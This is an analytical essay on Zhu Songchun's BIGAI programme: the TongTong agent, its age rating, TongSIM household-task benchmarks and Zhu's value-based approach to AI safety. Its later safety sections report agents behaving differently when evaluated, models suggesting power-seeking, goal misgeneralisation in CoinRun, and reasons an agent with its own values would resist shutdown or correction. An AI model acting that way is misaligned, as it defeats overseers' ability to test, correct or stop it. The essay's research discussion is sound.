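The platform can also test a model that lacks one of the abilities, such as a language model with no body, by using software from its own library to supply what is missing. But the score then partly reflects BIGAI's software, and a poor result may not be due to the model.

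### The age rating

In the abstract of his 2025 talk, Zhu put TongTong at the level of a three- or four-year-old child on the Tong Test. By March 2026, the team's own figure was five or six. The brochure says only that BIGAI reached that figure after "many comparison tests". It doesn't name the tasks, give TongTong's scores or report how any children did.

The rating is also hard to interpret. The method Peng and colleagues describe produces six numbers but has no step for converting them into an age. An agent could talk like a ten-year-old and handle objects like a toddler, and "five to six" would describe neither ability. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who has long worked on general AI, told Mindplex that general intelligence is not precisely defined the way temperature or pressure is. He considers such tests useful tools to play with, not definitive measurements.

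### The household tasks

BIGAI has published detailed scores only for other companies' models. TongSIM, the simulator, has 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor town. In December 2025 Sun and colleagues used it to give eight household tasks to 17 multimodal large models, which handle images as well as text. The tasks draw on research into early childhood. At each step, a model received pictures of the room and a written list of objects with their colours and positions, reasoned in words, and issued commands such as "pick up", which the simulator carried out. The team wrote prompts for the models but did not train them for the tasks.

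| Task | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gifts | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying rooms | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 vision pro |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 vision pro |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, 24.53. Taking the best score by any model on each task would raise the average to only about 27. The models did fairly well at recognising or choosing things and very badly at fitting things together in space.

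In a second test, ten models had to arrange seats for a group of simulated people. Each model had to interview the people about their preferences and quarrels, explore the room and find a plan that suited everyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, with an average score of 47.8. The leading models scored above 85 on avoiding conflicts between people, but much lower on meeting preferences that depended on the layout of the room. All ten satisfied strong preferences more often than weak ones, so they could to some extent tell what mattered most to people.

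These results support Zhu's view that the large models of 2025 were poor at physical tasks. They don't show how much of the weakness comes from the models' basic design, because the models had no practice with the simulator or its commands. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

The tests also provide no support for TongTong, which took part in neither. The household results include no scores from children, so they don't show how a child of five or six would do. Sun and colleagues did test people on a simpler task, collecting paper balls scattered around several rooms. The people succeeded every time, compared with 60% of the time for an agent trained by trial and error.

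### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download the TongSIM code, but the paper does not describe TongTong as part of the release. Other researchers can therefore repeat BIGAI's tests of large models, but they can judge TongTong only from demonstrations and the institute's descriptions.

It is also unclear whether TongTong contains a large language model. The brochure describes a combination of neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic, but doesn't identify the networks. BIGAI does use language models in TongSIM, where the background characters run partly on them. TongTong may use one too, since that would make its long conversations and ability to learn from books easier to explain, but this is a guess. If a large model supplies TongTong's language and much of its common sense, BIGAI is building on the technology that Zhu wants to replace.

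The most useful missing result is TongTong's score on the eight household tasks, compared with the scores of current large models and real five-year-olds. BIGAI already has the simulator, the tasks and the agent.

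## What does he say about the values and safety of general AI?

BIGAI gives TongTong values to motivate it, but Zhu also expects values to make general AI safe. In a September 2023 article, which Hannas and colleagues quote in translation, he attributed public fear of AI to distrust of large models. He described two levels of trust, one in a system's ability and the other in its values. "The core of trust between people is value identity," he wrote, meaning that people trust those who share their values. He thinks large models have no values of their own, so people could trust only their ability, however capable they became.

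Developers usually correct a large model by training it further on people's judgements of its answers. Zhu would build values into the agent's design, so that it avoids harm without needing a rule for every case. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2024 study as some evidence for his worry. The same model made very different decisions about the same ethical dilemma when the language changed, so its values did not seem firm.

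But people often trust someone without knowing their values. Airline passengers rely on the pilot's training, on inspections and on knowing who will answer for a crash. In *人机“信任”何以可能？*, Wang Liang and Liu Yufei argue that trust in AI is really reliance on its expected performance, and that emotional attachment can turn this reliance into a false sense of security. They would base trust on human control and clear responsibility. Their warning applies especially to TongTong, because people easily become attached to a friendly virtual child.

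### Giving machines a heart

Zhu calls his programme "giving machines a heart" (为机器立心), adapting a famous line by the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai about establishing a heart for heaven and earth. He draws more on Wang Yangming (1472–1529), whose school he calls the "Teachings of the Heart". In the *Science* feature that BIGAI supported, Zhu summarised Wang as holding that the mind shapes the reality people see. He concluded that AI needs a framework that imitates the brain's top-down processes, in which purposes and expectations guide perception.

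Wang was mainly interested in morality. Zhang Hongchen (2026), in *純乎天理之極*, interprets Wang's whole system as resting on an original moral mind. Wang called people's inborn sense of right and wrong *liangzhi*, or innate moral knowing. *Alignment Is Aiming at the Wrong Target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something like it as a goal for AI research. The post criticises current methods for attaching moral judgement to a model from outside, but doesn't offer a technical design.

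This part of Wang's philosophy is hard to apply to machines. He thought people already had moral knowledge and had to stop selfish desires from obscuring it. A machine has no such knowledge until engineers supply it, and a theory of innate knowledge doesn't specify what they should supply.

Zhu nevertheless calls Chinese teachings of the heart "crucial" to making general AI benefit people. Other Chinese scholars make more modest claims. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, recommend traditional principles such as putting people first, but as guidance for the people who develop and govern AI. Zhang Liang and Yu Quanlin (2024), in *机器无心人有心*, deny that anyone can create consciousness in a machine, but want Chinese AI products to have a "Chinese heart". Chinese philosophy could help people decide which values to build in. To show that it is crucial, Zhu would need to compare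 agents based on it with agents based on other traditions.

### The cage

Zhu made his most practical safety proposals during a panel at the SafeAI 2023 conference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how people could keep general AI agents in check. Zhu proposed starting each agent in a "cage" and gradually widening the range of abilities and values it may have. He compared this to self-driving cars, which operators first allow only on certain roads. He also wanted agents to have an explicit cognitive architecture, because people can control an agent better if they understand how it works.

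Gradual release is sensible and should catch many ordinary faults before they do much damage, but it works less well if an agent behaves differently during tests. *AI Alignment*, a survey that Zhu co-wrote (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), describes simulated agents that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them and reproduced more slowly during the evaluation. Such an agent's good behaviour in the cage would be weak evidence of how it would behave outside.

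An explicit architecture could help here, because examiners could inspect an agent's values as well as its behaviour. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which comes from outside Zhu's circle, similarly proposes keeping a system's learned objectives separate from the part that acts on them, so that institutions could inspect, certify and revise those objectives. In *由“心”及“智”*, the Beijing psychologists Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao also want to build psychological mechanisms into the design of AI, though the national laboratory that Zhu directs provided part of their funding.

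A readable label does not prove that the value behind it controls the agent. An agent could have a value function called "protect the baby" and still fail to recognise a baby, because BIGAI's design uses neural networks for perception. Examiners could test the label by changing the value and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted.

### Robots that learn what a person wants

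Zhu's best experimental evidence on values comes from *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a *Science Robotics* study he co-wrote. In the study, value alignment means that robots and a person come to agree on how much each goal matters. It is "bidirectional" because the robots have to learn what the person wants and the person has to understand what the robots have learned.

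The team built a computer game in which one person commands three robot scouts. The scouts must find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. Along the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The researchers gave each player percentages showing how important each goal was. The scouts had the list of goals but not the percentages, so they began by giving each goal 25%.

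In each round, every scout proposes a route and the player accepts or rejects it. The scouts then revise their estimate of the player's values. If the player rejects a route, the scout makes a new plan and follows it without asking again. The scouts calculate the chance that a player would accept a proposal like this:

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / [exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀)]

Here θ is the set of four weights, f₁ is the expected result for the four goals with the proposal, and f₀ is the expected result without it. β sets how reliably the player chooses the better option. After each answer, the scouts shift θ towards weights that would make that answer more likely. They also assume the player is trying to teach them, so they consider why the player gave this combination of answers rather than another.

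The final analysis covered 135 students at two University of California campuses, in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals, another also got a brief explanation of each proposal's benefits, and the third got a full explanation of the benefits and drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues scored how closely the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true one, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relation. The scores were 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there are no ties, a score of 0.5 means the two rankings put about three out of four pairs of goals in the same order.

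The players who got explanations also became better at estimating what the scouts thought the players wanted, while those who saw only proposals did not. Full explanations helped most, but players who got them took an average of 32 minutes to play, compared with 21 minutes for those who got none.

This is good evidence that robots can learn a person's priorities from a few answers, and that explaining their plans helps. It is much weaker evidence for Zhu's larger claim about safety, because the scouts already knew every goal that could matter and only had to learn how much each one mattered to the player. They also had no values of their own, because the researchers programmed them to adopt the player's. *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* distinguishes reaching a destination from deciding which destination to reach. Zhu's general AI would have to make that decision, but the scouts only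 had to reach the destination.

The study raises a problem for his theory linking trust to shared values. The scouts that explained themselves matched the players' values more closely, but the players did not trust them significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game was too safe to affect trust, since the scouts always reached the destination. That is plausible, but the experiment still does not support the link.

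### Are extinction warnings marketing?

In his July 2026 speech, Zhu argued that warnings of human extinction are to a considerable extent a marketing strategy of some AI start-ups. He reasoned that the more powerful and dangerous a company says its technology is, the more easily it attracts investors and keeps a high valuation. His main example was Anthropic, which he said had withheld Mythos 5 from the public as too dangerous, used the resulting scarcity to attract capital, and then begun a stock market listing with a target valuation of a trillion dollars. He said the industry calls this "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He added that AI safety and regulation still matter, and that he objected to exaggerating the danger to the point of extinction.

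Anthropic does have an interest in people believing that its models are powerful, but Zhu's view that the dangers of Mythos 5 are sales talk is hard to reconcile with what he said earlier in the same speech. He said that the American government had ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign access to Mythos 5 and another model on national security grounds, and he took this as evidence that advanced AI had become a strategic resource.

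Marketing also can't explain warnings from people who have no model to sell. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he warned about the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that people could lose control of it. Their forecasts may be wrong, but neither man needs them to raise money. The worry is fairly common among researchers. In a 2022 survey cited by Ji and colleagues, 36% of language-processing researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, though answers to such questions depend on the wording.

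Warnings have come from China too. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In an interview with 沈 (2023), he complained that AI companies were rushing to build large models while few people discussed how to prevent the risks. He considered the threat as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

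Zhu also co-authored a survey in which Ji and colleagues wrote that there was a non-trivial chance that people would build superintelligent AI, that it would pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human values, and that humanity would lose control of its future as a result. The survey has more than twenty authors, so Zhu may not agree with every sentence, but he put his name to a work that presents extinction as a serious research concern.

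Some of the evidence comes from experiments. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues questioned language models to see whether they would suggest seeking power. The models did so to a significant degree, and training on human feedback strengthened the tendency. Zhu could discount the study because Anthropic researchers led it, and a model's answers are weaker evidence than its actions. But unlike a sales pitch, the result can be checked by asking other models similar questions.

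### Would an agent with its own values be easier to control?

Research on large models partly supports Zhu. Ji and colleagues note that models sometimes give a wrong answer when they could give a more accurate one. This fits Zhu's view that ability alone doesn't make a system trustworthy. But research on power-seeking casts doubt on his claim that large models have no values. If a value is whatever regularly sways choices in one direction, a model that tends to favour gaining power has something close to a value, although nobody chose it.

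An agent with good values could help in situations nobody had foreseen, and it would need less supervision. Zhu also hopes it could apply the golden rule by imagining other people's minds. But the golden rule works best between beings with similar needs, so an agent that never tires might see nothing wrong with making a person work all night.

Slightly wrong values are a problem in an agent that sets its own tasks, because it can keep acting on the same mistake without being asked. When a system waits for instructions, people have a chance to notice the mistake before each job. Mistakes in an agent's values are hard to spot in training. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin in a game called CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

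Nearly any goal is also easier to achieve with more power. Ji and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that, under certain standard assumptions, the best strategies tend to involve gaining power. They list self-preservation as a similar danger, because an agent can't achieve its goal after people switch it off. Zhu's framework includes the agent's own interests among its values, and the Tong Test starts its scale of values with physical needs and survival. An agent built this way would have a reason to resist shutdown that it might not otherwise have.

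Learning can also change an agent's values, so a safe agent may not stay safe. People would need to be able to correct it, but an agent that cares about its present values has some reason to resist changes to them. I expect an agent that chooses its own tasks to be harder to control unless it also accepts correction.

Zhu's cage and explicit architecture would help with this, but both would be just as useful for an agent with no values of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends combining safe design with monitoring and outside controls that limit the damage when the design fails. Values inside the agent could be one of these safeguards, but relying on them alone would be reckless.

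### Who chooses the values?

People disagree about values, so somebody has to decide which ones an agent gets and how it ranks them. Xu Yingjin (徐), in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, wants AI to preserve harmless cultural differences while removing harmful prejudice. Like Zhu, he thinks this requires a different architecture from large models. He defines a prejudice as an assumption that an agent keeps despite obvious counterexamples. One could use this definition to identify a stubborn agent, but not to settle a dispute between two reasonable people about whether privacy matters more than public order.

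Hannas and colleagues, writing for CSET, think the Chinese state would benefit from Zhu's answer. They argue that China's leaders fear large models because the models' output is hard to censor. They write that a general AI driven by "socialist Party values" would stay within limits the leadership finds comfortable and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". They are inferring how the state could use such a system. Zhu doesn't mention the Party or socialism in the passages they quote. He says large models must understand "human value orientation" before people can safely use them in areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods.

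In a June 2026 speech printed by *China Science Daily*, Zhu also asked how humans could keep their independence and build a relationship of trust with AI. He predicted that "moral strength" (德力), which includes judging values and searching for meaning, would become people's main advantage.

CSET's inference is still reasonable. Zhu's institute depends on the state, and he holds a political advisory post. In the same June speech he promoted a social simulator for governing large cities, based on population data on the scale of a million people. A city government that bought an agent for such work would probably want a say in its values. But the state can make that demand without Zhu's architecture. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so an explicit value system would mainly make obedience easier to check.

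The agent could also influence its users. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, warn of "reverse value alignment", in which people gradually hand over authority to a machine and adopt its values. Zhu says BIGAI's agents already have demonstration uses in education and elderly care, where users may be especially easy to influence. If the architecture is as explicit as he intends, BIGAI could publish TongTong's values and their ranking, so parents, patients and CSET's analysts could see whose values they reflect.
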